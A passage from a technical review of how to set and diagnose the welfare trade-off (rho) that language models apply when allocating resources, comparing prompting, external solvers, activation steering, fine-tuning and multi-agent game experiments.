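The models' defaults may be the findings least likely to transfer to dividing a training budget. In the diagnosis test, some models deferred so often that their baseline costs were extreme, and in triage the baselines ranged from moderately to strongly cautious. Models may have learned that caution specifically for medical questions. Dividing a budget has no equally obvious cautious answer, except perhaps an even split, so defaults might interfere less with a stated rho, or interfere in a different way.

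Researchers can also set the amount without prompting, by varying the strength of a steering vector. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition (2026)*, stronger steering produced larger shifts in time preference. For triage, Yamin and colleagues suggest applying a fixed threshold to the model's probability estimates outside the model, and choosing that threshold using cases that clinicians have reviewed. For allocation, the model could similarly estimate the conversion rates and ordinary code could calculate the split. The code would apply rho exactly, but a bad estimate of someone's conversion rate would still give them the wrong share.

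## Telling wrong values from wrong calculation

Suppose a prompt specifies rho = 0.5 in the 100-unit example. A should get 75 units, but the model gives A 60. There are at least four possible explanations. The model may weigh the two people differently than instructed, misread the principle, fail to work out the best split, or fall back on a trained default such as dividing evenly. The explanation matters because a clearer prompt might fix a misreading but won't fix bad arithmetic.

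### One wrong split, several causes

If the model uses the stated conversion rate of 3, giving A 60 units implies a rho of about 0.27. But at rho = 0.5 the correct split is proportional to the conversion rates, so a model that applies rho = 0.5 perfectly and takes A's rate to be 1.5 also gives A 60.

The table shows how many units A would get from five kinds of model. Four of them give A 60 units when the target is 0.5, so trying other targets helps tell them apart.

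| What the model does | Target 0.5 | Target 0 (Nash) | Target −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 75 | 50 | 37 |
| Always acts on rho = 0.27 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Takes A's rate to be 1.5 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Gives A's term in the welfare function a weight of 0.7 | 60 | 41 | 33 |
| Goes 40 percent of the way from an even split to the right answer | 60 | 50 | 45 |

The Nash column is especially useful because the Nash split doesn't depend on the conversion rates. A model whose only error is misjudging A's rate still gives A 50 in that column, so any other answer points to a different cause.

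However, the misjudged rate and the pull towards an even split produce the same numbers in every column. Swapping the rates, so that B has the threefold advantage, may distinguish the two explanations. At a target of 0.5, a model that always halves A's rate will then give A about 14 units, while a model drawn towards an even split will give A 40. But a model that treats any threefold advantage as 1.5-fold, whoever has it, will also give A 40. In that case, the researcher has to ask the model separately how much welfare each person would get.

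A model's written reasoning sometimes shows what went wrong. Hosseini and Khanna reproduce an answer in which GPT-4o sets out to find a "Max-Min" allocation of four goods among three people. After three goods have been allocated, the people's shares are worth 47, 48 and 20 to them. The last good should go to the person with 20, who values it at 23, but GPT-4o gives it to the person with 47, who values it at 5. The result is (52, 48, 20) instead of (47, 48, 43). The reasoning suggests that GPT-4o lost track of who was worst off, whereas the allocation alone might suggest that it gives no priority to the worst-off person.

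Misreadings are harder to find in the numbers, because a model can calculate correctly from the wrong principle. Han and colleagues recommend asking a model to give both its recommendation and the criterion it applied. That could catch a model that equalises units when asked to equalise welfare. But the models' stated costs matched their decisions poorly in the diagnosis test, so a correct report is only weak evidence that the model applied the criterion.

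### Why behaviour fits any goal

Observing more choices won't, in general, reveal whether an agent has the wrong values or calculates wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R, which scores actions, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. Even if an observer knows the agent's behaviour perfectly, any pair (p, R) for which p(R) equals that behaviour could be the true one.

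Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some such pair. They prove this by choosing a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed behaviour. So a model that gives A all 100 units may be applying a utilitarian welfare function correctly or a maximin one very badly. It may even have a reward function that favours the lowest possible total and a planner that always picks the option with the least reward.

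Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out that last reading, even though it sounds silly. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program. A planner that ignores its goal is also about as simple as an explanation can be, because the program needs little more than the behaviour. They argue less formally that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer, since it has to include which mistakes the agent makes and how large they are.

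An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about the goal or the planner, which observation alone can't supply. A common one is that the agent usually picks better options and errs at random. The logit model used to estimate rho assumes this, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the assumption can fail when mistakes are systematic. For example, if a model always wrongly takes A's rate to be 1.5, it gives A 60 units every time, and the fit returns a rho of 0.27 with almost no noise.

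Other tests rely on different assumptions. The diagnosis test assumes that models act on the probabilities they report, and the split formula assumes that they accept the stated conversion rates. Abels and colleagues model preferences and imperfect decision-making together, but they also have to assume what form the imperfections take. Asking a model to show its working doesn't avoid the problem, because the working is also behaviour, and researchers have to assume that it reflects how the model reached the split. Most of these assumptions seem sensible, and experiments can check some of them.

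### Testing each objective alone

A useful check is whether a model can achieve each objective when it doesn't have to trade it off against another. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a test where a model assigns tasks to workers on behalf of a company. In each of 30 rounds, the model assigns four tasks to four workers, whose productivities (1, 7, 13 and 19) it must work out from data on past earnings. A worker's pay depends only on the size of their tasks, while the company's revenue from a task is its size times the worker's productivity. Revenue is highest when the most productive worker always gets the biggest task, and about 30 percent lower when total pay is equalised.

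The main prompt asks for high revenue and small differences in pay, without saying how to weigh them. Fish and colleagues calculate three scores from 18 randomly generated versions of the task:

- The litmus score places the outcome between the most equal result (0) and the one with the highest revenue (1).
- The reliability score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the litmus score across versions.
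- The competency score comes from extra runs in which the prompt gives only one of the goals. It averages revenue, as a share of the maximum, with 1 minus the pay gap, as a share of the largest possible gap.

The February 2026 edition covers 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025, including these:

| Model | Litmus | Reliability | Competency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
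| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Every model except Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored below 0.35, on the equality side. In the simulated town, by contrast, GPT-5 made the least equal allocations of all 20 models. The prompt here explicitly makes equal pay a goal, and the productivities are fairly easy to work out, so GPT-5's unequal allocations in the town may come more from the difficulty of that task than from the model's values.

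Claude 4.1 Opus's results show why reliability needs its own score. The model was good at each goal separately, but its litmus scores were all either below 0.4 or above 0.8, a split that its average of 0.19 doesn't show. Calculation errors are an unlikely cause. The model may have interpreted an ambiguous instruction differently on different runs.

The litmus score alone would be a poor guide to values because it depends almost entirely on revenue. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the most efficient assignment earns about 32,000 more than the equal-pay one and creates a pay gap of about 3,300. The formula doesn't rescale these amounts, so the revenue difference far outweighs the pay gap. A model that gave the biggest tasks to the least productive workers would do badly on both revenue and equality but still score 0, the same as a model that made pay perfectly equal. Fish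 and colleagues separately measure how far outcomes fall short of the best available trade-offs, and find that this shortfall correlates strongly with competency.

The competency score is also more lenient than it looks. A model that equalised pay whatever the prompt asked for would score 1.0 for equality and about 0.7 for revenue, which averages to about 0.85. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 0.71, so its litmus score is little evidence of its values. Competency scores around 0.97 are more convincing, though separate scores for the two goals would be better than an average.

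Some outside evidence suggests that the litmus score reflects a value. Fish and colleagues report that companies whose models lean further towards equality also have models that Americans rate as more slanted towards the Democratic Party, though they compared only four companies. They recommend using the scores to rank models rather than interpreting 0.69 as a general preference for efficiency.

None of these runs specifies how much revenue to give up for equality, so they don't measure steerability. Another test in *EconEvals* asks models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum later for a user. Without a stated interest rate, the models chose as if they had annual rates of roughly 4 to 11 percent. When the prompt stated a rate, the 15 models that Fish and colleagues tested chose correctly 94 to 100 percent of the time, even though the two options were close in value at that rate. Models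 seem able to follow a stated number despite their defaults when each choice needs only a short calculation. An equivalent prompt for the work task would state how much revenue the company would sacrifice to narrow the pay gap by a dollar.

### When the default outweighs the prompt

Some defaults resist instructions. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) told models to play a student who is weak at maths. Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91 percent of the problems right, compared with 92.5 percent when it played a strong student.

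The researchers then amplified the prompt. At each step they computed the model's scores for every possible next token twice, once with the student prompt and once with a standard assistant prompt, and combined them:

score = student score + strength × (student score − assistant score)

At a strength of 0, the model behaves normally. Accuracy in the weak role fell to 31.5 percent at a strength of 1 and to 11 percent at 2. The prompt had apparently pushed the scores in the right direction all along, but not far enough to change most answers. This suggests that the model has a strong default rather than that it misread the prompt.

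The same method could help diagnose a failed allocation. Imagine that a model chooses between a 50/50 split and giving A everything. It gives A everything 2 percent of the time with a standard prompt (log-odds of −4) and 27 percent of the time with a utilitarian prompt (log-odds of −1), so it still usually splits evenly. A strength of 1 adds the difference of 3 again, which brings the log-odds to 2 and the rate to 88 percent. If amplification had no effect, a misreading or a failure to calculate would be a more likely explanation for the even splits.

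Amplification changes other things too. At a strength of 2, Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy in the strong role fell to 75.5 percent. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions in only one field, a strength of 1 raised its refusals of off-topic questions from 18 to 61 percent but lowered its acceptance of legitimate ones from 99 to 73 percent. Acceptance fell for all five models in Dong and colleagues' results, although they say it stays stable or improves. For a target like rho = 0.5, too much amplification could push the split past 75 units.

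All five models are open-weight, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involves allocation. Playing a weak student conflicts directly with training to give correct answers, while dividing 100 units by an unusual rule probably conflicts less with training, except perhaps when the rule leaves someone with nothing. Models also differ in how strongly they default to correct answers. Olmo-3.1-32B got only 19 percent right in the weak role without any amplification.

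### Leaving the calculation to a solver

Ordinary code could also compute the split when the principle isn't stated as a value of rho. The language model could translate the principle into an objective, such as "maximise the lowest welfare level", and pass it to a solver, a program that finds the best allocation. For the problem given to GPT-4o, with four goods and three people, a program could check all 81 complete allocations almost instantly. This also makes misreadings of the principle easier to catch, because someone can read the objective before running the program.

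This works only if the model hands over the calculation. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) writes the search for an envy-free allocation as a formal optimisation problem but leaves the language model to judge whether an allocation is envy-free, so errors in that judgment would remain.

*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the full proposal. It uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers, and simulates 2,100 beneficiaries over 12 weeks, with enough staff to phone 210 of them a week. A prompt specifies two groups to prioritize, such as older people and people with little education. Gemini Pro writes 20 candidate reward functions as code, a planning algorithm turns each into a calling policy, and a simulation scores how well each policy serves each group. A separate program then selects the best candidate using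 the utilitarian, Nash or maximin function, whichever the user prefers. The welfare function therefore balances the two requests rather than the welfare levels of individual beneficiaries.

Verma and colleagues compared this with the system in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024), where the language model also picks the winner. The separate program did better on both the total gain and the smaller of the two groups' gains, whichever welfare function it used. Giving the language model examples in its prompt of how to weigh the candidates helped only slightly. The language model sometimes picked a candidate when another was at least as good for both groups and better for one. No preference between the groups can explain that, so it looks like a mistake.

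The difference was larger when the researchers also asked both systems to avoid shifting benefits between other groups. The language model's total gain for the prioritised groups fell from 6.8 percent to about zero, while its measure of unwanted shifts barely improved, from 0.30 to 0.28. With the separate program, the gain rose from 13.1 to 15.4 percent and the measure of unwanted shifts fell from 0.32 to 0.10. An extra objective shouldn't increase the gain, so part of that rise may be noise. The simulation used synthetic effects for the phone calls, so these percentages may not hold for real beneficiaries.

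### What the solver still needs

The results got worse when the estimates of the candidates came from a language model instead of the simulation, though they still beat the systems in which the model made the choice. Verma and colleagues also prove a limit on how much bad estimates can reduce W. If every estimate lies between c times the true score and the true score divided by c, the best option may look worse by a factor of c and the chosen one better by the same factor, so the loss in W is at most 1 − c². With c = 0.9, that is 19 percent.

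That guarantee covers W, not any one person's share. Suppose the specified function is utilitarian and the true conversion rates are 1.1 for A and 1 for B. If the model estimates A's rate at 0.99, the solver gives all 100 units to B. Total welfare falls by only 9 percent, from 110 to 100, but A gets none of the 100 units instead of all of them.

Language models may be able to help people report what they want. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used them as stand-ins for people in a simulated course allocation and raised its efficiency by up to 20 percent. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) reports nearly efficient auctions with up to five times fewer questions, though language models also played the bidders. A model's trained default could still bias the estimates. For example, a model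 that leans towards equality might report conversion rates that are too close together, and the solver would use them. Asking for the estimates in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the principle would be a simple precaution.

Someone also has to choose the constraints. If two people both want one indivisible item, giving it to either of them cannot be envy-free. A solver that must find an envy-free allocation will either report failure or, if the other constraints allow it, give the item to nobody. Weaker standards include EF1 and the maximin share, which Han and colleagues test. The maximin share guarantees each person at least the value they could get by dividing the items themselves and receiving the bundle they value least. A solver can apply any of these standards, but they can lead to different allocations.

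A solver also can't determine whose welfare to count. Verma and colleagues' prompts asked for priority for people with "low" income without defining it, so the researchers had to pick a cutoff to evaluate the results. The effect on individuals can be large. Suppose the 100-unit example has a third person, C, who gets half a unit of welfare from each unit. Under maximin, A, B and C get 10, 30 and 60 units. If the prompt leaves C out, B gets 75 units instead of 30.

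## Steering through activations and fine-tuning

Besides prompting a model, researchers can change how it divides things by altering its internal activity while it runs, as Cook and colleagues did with their control vectors, or by training it further on examples of the choices it should make. The four criteria for prompts (direction, amount, rewording and transfer) apply to both methods. Activation steering looks promising on amount because its strength is adjustable, but adjusting the strength may change something other than rho.

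### Finding a direction and adding it

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The difference between the activations under two contrasting prompts gives a direction, and researchers add a multiple of it while the model answers a new prompt:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A positive strength pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away.

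*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* derives its steering direction from two prompts that had Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model, play a dictator game in which it could keep or give away money. The prompts differ in a single word, "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away 49.1 percent on average with "generous", 22.1 percent with "selfish" and 46.4 percent with neither, so the contrast mostly captures the effect of "selfish".

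The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. They selected 2,048 features that consistently distinguished the two prompts across nine versions of the pair with different budgets and wordings. To test whether these features influence giving, they ran the generous prompt but replaced some feature values with those from the selfish one. Replacing the 328 features most associated with multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, while replacing 328 features chosen at random from the rest of the set lowered it by 0.6 points.

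They built the steering vector from 655 of the features and applied it to a neutral prompt. Positive strengths moved the model towards an even split, and negative ones towards giving nothing. The same vector raised offers in an ultimatum game, contributions to a shared pot, and investment in the trust game described earlier. The vector therefore does well on direction and transfer.

### What a generosity vector changes

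The most informative of the other games are dictator games in which the recipient gets either 25 cents or $4 for each dollar the model gives up. The formula with a weight on the chooser's own payoff predicts these gifts out of $100:

| How the model weighs the payoffs | Gift at 25 cents per dollar | Gift at $4 per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Equally, rho = 0 | $50 | $50 |
| Equally, rho = 0.5 | $20 | $80 |
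| Equally, rho = −1 | $67 | $33 |
| Own payoff three times as much, rho = 0 | $25 | $25 |

In the experiment, positive steering raised giving in both games and negative steering lowered it. Changing the weight on the model's own payoff moves both gifts in the same direction, as happened here, whereas changing rho moves them in opposite directions. So the vector seems mainly to change how the model weighs its own payoff against someone else's. An impartial allocator has no payoff of its own, so changing that weight would not affect its allocations.

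Alternatively, the vector may make the model more likely to answer "half" when dividing something. Some of its features promote words such as "split", "equal" and "50", and others promote "zero" and "minimal". Positive steering also raised the lowest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game. A more generous responder would accept less, so a preference for even splits fits this result better than generosity does. Steering barely changed the answers to the three numerical puzzles, but those involve no division between people. If this explanation is right, the vector would pull an impartial allocator towards 50/50 in the 100-unit example, whether the prompt specified utilitarian welfare or maximin.

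### When stronger steering backfires

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. The model answered each dilemma under altruistic and non-altruistic instructions. Sun and Zhang then tested the vector on games, which checks whether it transfers beyond the dilemmas used to build it.

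In a dictator game with $100, average giving rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a steering strength of 3. Steering moved giving in the right direction, but $55 is more than an even-handed chooser would give at any rho below 1. Someone who wanted even-handedness would have to find a weaker setting by trial and error.

Negative steering was less reliable. Offers fell slightly as the steering strength was lowered to −2, but below that they rose again in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so that subtracting one doesn't produce the other. The choice of prompts may also matter. Without instructions, Qwen already behaved much as it did when instructed to be non-altruistic, so the vector contained little information about how to make it more selfish. Llama's default was close to its generous behaviour, and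 reversing its vector did lower giving.

Steering also changed the model's explanations, but its choices did not always change to match. In one game, the model had cost another player $100 and had to decide how much compensation to pay. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, another language model's altruism ratings of the responses tripled, while the payments rose by only half. The mismatch was worse with a forgiveness vector. In a trust game with a player who had previously betrayed the model, stronger steering led it to write about rebuilding confidence while sending less money. An evaluator who read only the explanations would have concluded that the steering worked. At extreme strengths, the responses became less coherent and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

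### Tuning the strength to a target

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, came closer to setting a specific numerical value. They offered Llama-3.3-70B a choice between 50 tokens for certain and a 50 percent chance of a larger prize. Without steering, the model's switching point (the prize at which it picks the gamble half the time) was about 125 tokens.

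To get a steering direction, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's choice from its activations. For each target switching point, they tried a range of steering strengths, then narrowed the range to find the best one. They could place the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens.

This control of the amount is impressive, but the error is small partly because the search keeps adjusting the strength until the measured switching point is close to the target. The result shows that a suitable strength exists for this lottery, but not that the same strength would work if the certain payment were 80 tokens.

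If the model values a gamble by the power mean of its two outcomes, the lottery's switching point is 50 × 2^(1/rho). A switching point of 200 then gives a rho of 0.5, and 125 gives about 0.76. These exponents describe attitudes to risk, and a model that is cautious with its own tokens needn't favour the worst-off person when it divides things among others.

A switching point of 30 doesn't correspond to any exponent. It means the model usually takes a coin flip for 40 tokens over a guaranteed 50, which makes no sense for anyone who wants more tokens. The probe may have partly learned to recognise when the model was about to choose the option labelled "risky". Renaming the options would be an easy way to check.

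Simple prompts gave much coarser control. Calling the agent "barely" risk-taking had no effect, while calling it "slightly" risk-taking moved the switching point sharply, to 20 or 25 tokens. Prompts with six worked examples did better in the ultimatum game. As Fan and colleagues increased the share of examples that accepted the offer, the lowest offer the model would accept fell gradually from about 40 tokens to 10. But in the lottery, the same technique left the switching point at around 100.

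None of these prompts stated the target, for example "take the gamble if the prize is above 80 tokens". Such an instruction would be equivalent to specifying rho, and GPT-5.4 followed stated ratios closely in the triage test. The results show that steering can be smoother than vague descriptions and, in the lottery, than worked examples, but not that it beats a precise instruction.

The ultimatum results also show that a vector's name is not a reliable guide to its effect. Fan and colleagues labelled accepted offers as altruistic, so their altruism vector makes the model accept smaller offers, whereas the vector in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* makes it demand larger ones. Accepting is weak evidence of altruism, because a purely selfish responder would also accept any positive offer.

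### Training on a utility function

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it on additional examples. To fine-tune a model towards a welfare function, researchers can take many situations, calculate the best choice in each under that function, and train the model to reproduce those choices.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this for two utility functions. The self-interested one counts only the agent's own expected payoff. The moral one is based on the idea of acting as you would want everyone to act:

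U = (1 − kappa) × (own payoff, given the other player's expected choice) + kappa × (own payoff if the other player acts the same way)

They set kappa to 0.5. Neither function is a social welfare function, because neither includes the other player's payoff, but the training method would be the same for one.

For each function, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each example included the calculation and the answer. They then estimated the trained model's preferences from its choices in this game, a trust game and an ultimatum game. The estimates include weights for disliking being ahead of or behind the other player, both of which should be zero.

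| | Before training | Self-interested: target | Self-interested: result | Moral: target | Moral: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |

The moral agent's kappa moved 79 percent of the way to its target, but its dislike of being ahead moved only 27 percent of the way. Training seems to have added the specified value without removing much of the default one. The self-interested agent's kappa moved in the wrong direction, though Lu and colleagues note that kappa is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave much as it does.

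In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 45 points if they cooperate and 15 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 10. Given the self-interested agent's stated beliefs about the other player, its expected score as first mover was about 28 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting, yet it cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too many games in which the first player should cooperate. If so, the agent may have learned to give a common answer instead of calculating the best one.

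Transfer to the ultimatum game was worse. When the choice was between accepting 15 points and rejecting the offer and getting 10, the self-interested agent rejected the offer in all 50 runs. Before it was trained to be self-interested, GPT-4o had accepted about half the time.

### Tests further from the training game

Lu and colleagues also asked the agents about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians. The self-interested agent rated its willingness to buy one at 87.5 out of 100 if a coworker was riding with it and 20 if a family member was. The moral agent's ratings were about 67 and 66. The researchers interpret the gap between the self-interested agent's ratings as self-interest responding to personal stakes, but the agent is a passenger in both cases, and its utility function gives no weight to relatives. It also had almost no interest in a car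 that protects its passengers, which is what a self-interested passenger should want.

In another test, two agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. If each seller maximised its own profit in a single round, both would charge 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge 1.93. The moral agents charged the least, often slightly below 1.47 when the prompt encouraged competition. Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences may favour competition.

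However, the utility function predicts the opposite. It gives weight to the profit each seller would earn if the other charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. With the published demand formula and a kappa of 0.5, two sellers who followed the function exactly would settle at a price of about 1.71. The function ignores customers, so acting morally in this sense means considering only the other seller. Training clearly changed how the agents behaved in new settings, but the changes didn't follow from the specified function.

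Before fine-tuning, the researchers tried persona prompts that described GPT-4o as either self-interested or balancing self-interest with moral concern. With both prompts, the model cooperated often, but its cooperation had no stable relationship to the payoffs. These prompts are a weak comparison for fine-tuning because they contained no utility function or weights and limited answers to 20 characters, which left no room for reasoning. Two small reasoning models from 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini, behaved much as the self-interested utility function predicts without any fine-tuning. A prompt that stated the function and let the model reason would be a better comparison.

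### Fitting a prompt to data

Searching for a prompt that produces the desired choices takes less compute than changing the model. *General Social Agents* uses two methods of this kind to predict human behaviour. One finds the mixture of prompts whose answers best match human data, and the other adjusts numbers inside a prompt, such as the weight on one's own payoff.

The main danger is overfitting. The prompt "You randomly offer between $6 and $9" could reproduce people's offers in a $20 dictator game perfectly but would be useless in a $5 one. The researchers therefore base prompts on a theory of behaviour and check them on a different game from the one used to choose them. With GPT-4o, prompts describing levels of strategic reasoning reduced prediction error by 53 to 73 percent in four new games, compared with no such prompt. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types sometimes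 fit one game but didn't carry over to others.

To steer a model towards a welfare function, one could replace the human data with the splits that are correct under that function. The earlier hypothetical model produces a slope of −0.30 when the prompt specifies rho = −1, which implies a slope of −0.5. If the model always produces 60 percent of the implied slope, the prompt would need to specify rho = −5, which implies a slope of about −0.83, to get a slope of −0.5.

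This could correct the amount without access to the model's internals. But anyone reading the prompt would misunderstand what the agent was supposed to do, and a newer model that followed instructions accurately would become far too egalitarian. The correction would also need testing on new conversion rates and wordings, and retesting after every model update.

### Testing control of rho

None of these studies shows control of rho for an impartial allocator. The steering experiments give the model a stake, and the fine-tuning experiment uses functions about the agent's own payoff. But Fan and colleagues' method could be adapted fairly easily. The model would choose between welfare levels of (50, 50) and (n, 30) for two other people, and the researcher would vary n. The switching point depends on rho:

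| Rho | Value of n at which the options tie |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0 | 83 |
| −1 | 150 |
| Below about −1.36 | No tie, (50, 50) always wins |

The researcher would choose the steering strength using some pairs and then test it on others, including pairs with the options reordered and renamed. The researcher would then give the model the 100-unit problem, in which it has to construct a split, at several conversion rates.

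The test would also have to distinguish a lower rho from a simple preference for equality, because the equal option in the table also has the higher minimum. Hosseini and Khanna's choice between (45, 45, 45) and (52, 48, 51) separates the two. A model steered with a vector that lowers rho should still choose the second option, which is better for everyone, whereas a vector that promotes equal numbers would push it towards the first.

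## Whether prompted values survive interaction with other agents

Recipients in a dictator test cannot respond, but most deployed agents deal with people and other agents that can. An agent's choices will then depend on how it expects them to respond as well as on how it weighs their welfare. A model could therefore follow its specified function perfectly in a dictator test and seem to abandon it when others can respond.

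### What a cooperative move reveals

In the Centipede Game, two players take turns choosing to take the pot, which ends the game, or to pass. The pot is 40 units on the first turn and grows by 40 each turn, up to the sixth. A player who takes the pot gets three-quarters of it, and the other player gets the rest. In one version, both players get nothing if neither ever takes the pot.

A first player who passes could be showing concern for the other player, but could also be selfish. Taking the pot is worth 30 units. Passing is worth 20 if the other player then takes the pot, and 90 if the other player passes and the first player takes it on turn three. A selfish player should therefore pass if the chance of the other player passing is above one in seven. Passing also can't be used to infer rho. Both payoffs grow in proportion from turn to turn, so every function in the power-mean family ranks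 ending the game on turn six highest.

Planning causes a similar problem. In a game where each token a player contributes returns 0.5 tokens to that player and 0.8 to a partner, a selfish player would give nothing in a single round, because the player loses half of each token contributed. But if the partner copies the player's previous move, a token contributed now brings back another 0.8 in the next round. A selfish player who looks ahead would therefore contribute in every round except the last, while one who looks only at the current round would never contribute.

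A model might also reward a partner for past generosity. No welfare function can represent this behavior, because a welfare function depends only on final welfare levels.

Some evidence suggests that prompted values still influence play in the intended direction. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, play the Centipede Game. Social value orientation measures how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff relative to their own. When the prompt described a more prosocial orientation, the models were generally less likely to take the pot, except on the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, where passing would hurt both players.

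The researchers prompted the models with orientations measured in human players and compared the models' play with those players' choices. The prompts reduced the average error by 25 percent in the version that ends with nothing and by 36 percent in a version that ends with an equal split. But in the first version, an agent choosing at random still matched people better than six of the eight models did. The models also had to answer without reasoning, and three of them usually failed a test of their understanding of the rules. The results therefore support prompts as a way to change direction, but provide little evidence about whether a prompt can produce a chosen amount of concern.

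### Estimating values and mistakes together

Abels and colleagues tried to separate a model's values from its other reasons for acting. Their Preference-Behavior Model starts with a function that scores each outcome of a two-player game:

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × (payoff gap) + v × environmental outcome

The weights m, e and v represent how much the agent cares about payoffs, equality and the environment, and a is the partner's share of the weight on payoffs. A negative e means the agent likes inequality. The absolute values of m, e and v add up to 1.

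Some settings correspond to welfare functions. With a = 0.5 and no weight on equality or the environment, U ranks outcomes by total payoff, which is utilitarian. The lower of two payoffs equals half their sum minus half the gap between them, so a = 0.5, m = 2/3 and e = 1/3 gives maximin. If m and e are both 1/2, the agent weights equality more heavily than maximin does and will sometimes accept lower payoffs for both parties to narrow the gap, such as (45, 45) over (46, 50).

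Five more parameters describe how the agent turns these values into choices:

- Precision (beta) is how reliably the agent picks the action it values most, like lambda in the logit model.
- The discount factor (delta) is how much weight later rounds get.
- The short-sightedness parameter (omega) is the probability that the agent considers only the current round.
- Repetition bias (b) is a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous move.
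- The lapse rate (epsilon) is the probability that the agent picks an action at random.

Each player chooses a whole number of tokens from 0 to 10, so there are 11 possible actions. The probability of each one is

P = (1 − epsilon) × [(1 − omega) × P(looking ahead) + omega × P(current round only)] + epsilon / 11

The researchers estimated the values and the five behavioural parameters together from the models' choices. In the earlier example with a copying partner, early contributions could come from altruism or from selfish planning. The last round helps distinguish them, because only an altruist has a reason to contribute then.

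The experiments used three games. In the public goods game, contributing lowers the player's own earnings but raises the players' total earnings. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of their savings if their combined contributions are too small. In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and the prompt gave the model the exact rule its scripted partner would follow.

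Three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played each game under 24 persona profiles and with no profile. Every combination covered 500 scenarios, 100 of which were repeated ten times. The models also took 15 one-shot preference tests, ten established and five new.

Only one profile corresponds to a power-mean welfare function over the two players' payoffs. It is utilitarian, telling the model to care equally about both players and ignore inequality. None specifies maximin. The experiment therefore tests prompted values in general and provides little direct evidence about egalitarian welfare functions.

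### How well the profiles showed up

The estimated weights broadly followed the profiles. Their correlation with the intended weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool resource dilemma and 0.83 in the one-shot tests. These correlations overstate how precise the steering was, because many profiles are extreme and a model can produce a high correlation by getting those right.

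| What the weight measures | Intended | Average in games | Average in one-shot tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share (a) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share (a) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Equality (e) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Equality (e) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Payoffs (m) | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Payoffs (m) | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Payoffs (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The models clearly distinguished "care only about yourself" from "care only about others". But intended payoff weights of 1/3 and 1/2 produced almost the same average in the games. Maximin requires an intermediate balance, with exactly half as much weight on equality as on payoffs, so getting the extremes right wouldn't be enough.

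The prompts probably cause some of the error, because they describe the priorities in words without giving weights. One profile describes the model as caring deeply about its own payoff and equality, and another adds the environment. The researchers translate these as weights of 1/2 each and 1/3 each, but a reader could reasonably choose other numbers. Each profile also had only one wording. The results show that verbal priorities don't reliably convey a numerical balance. A prompt that gave the formula might do better.

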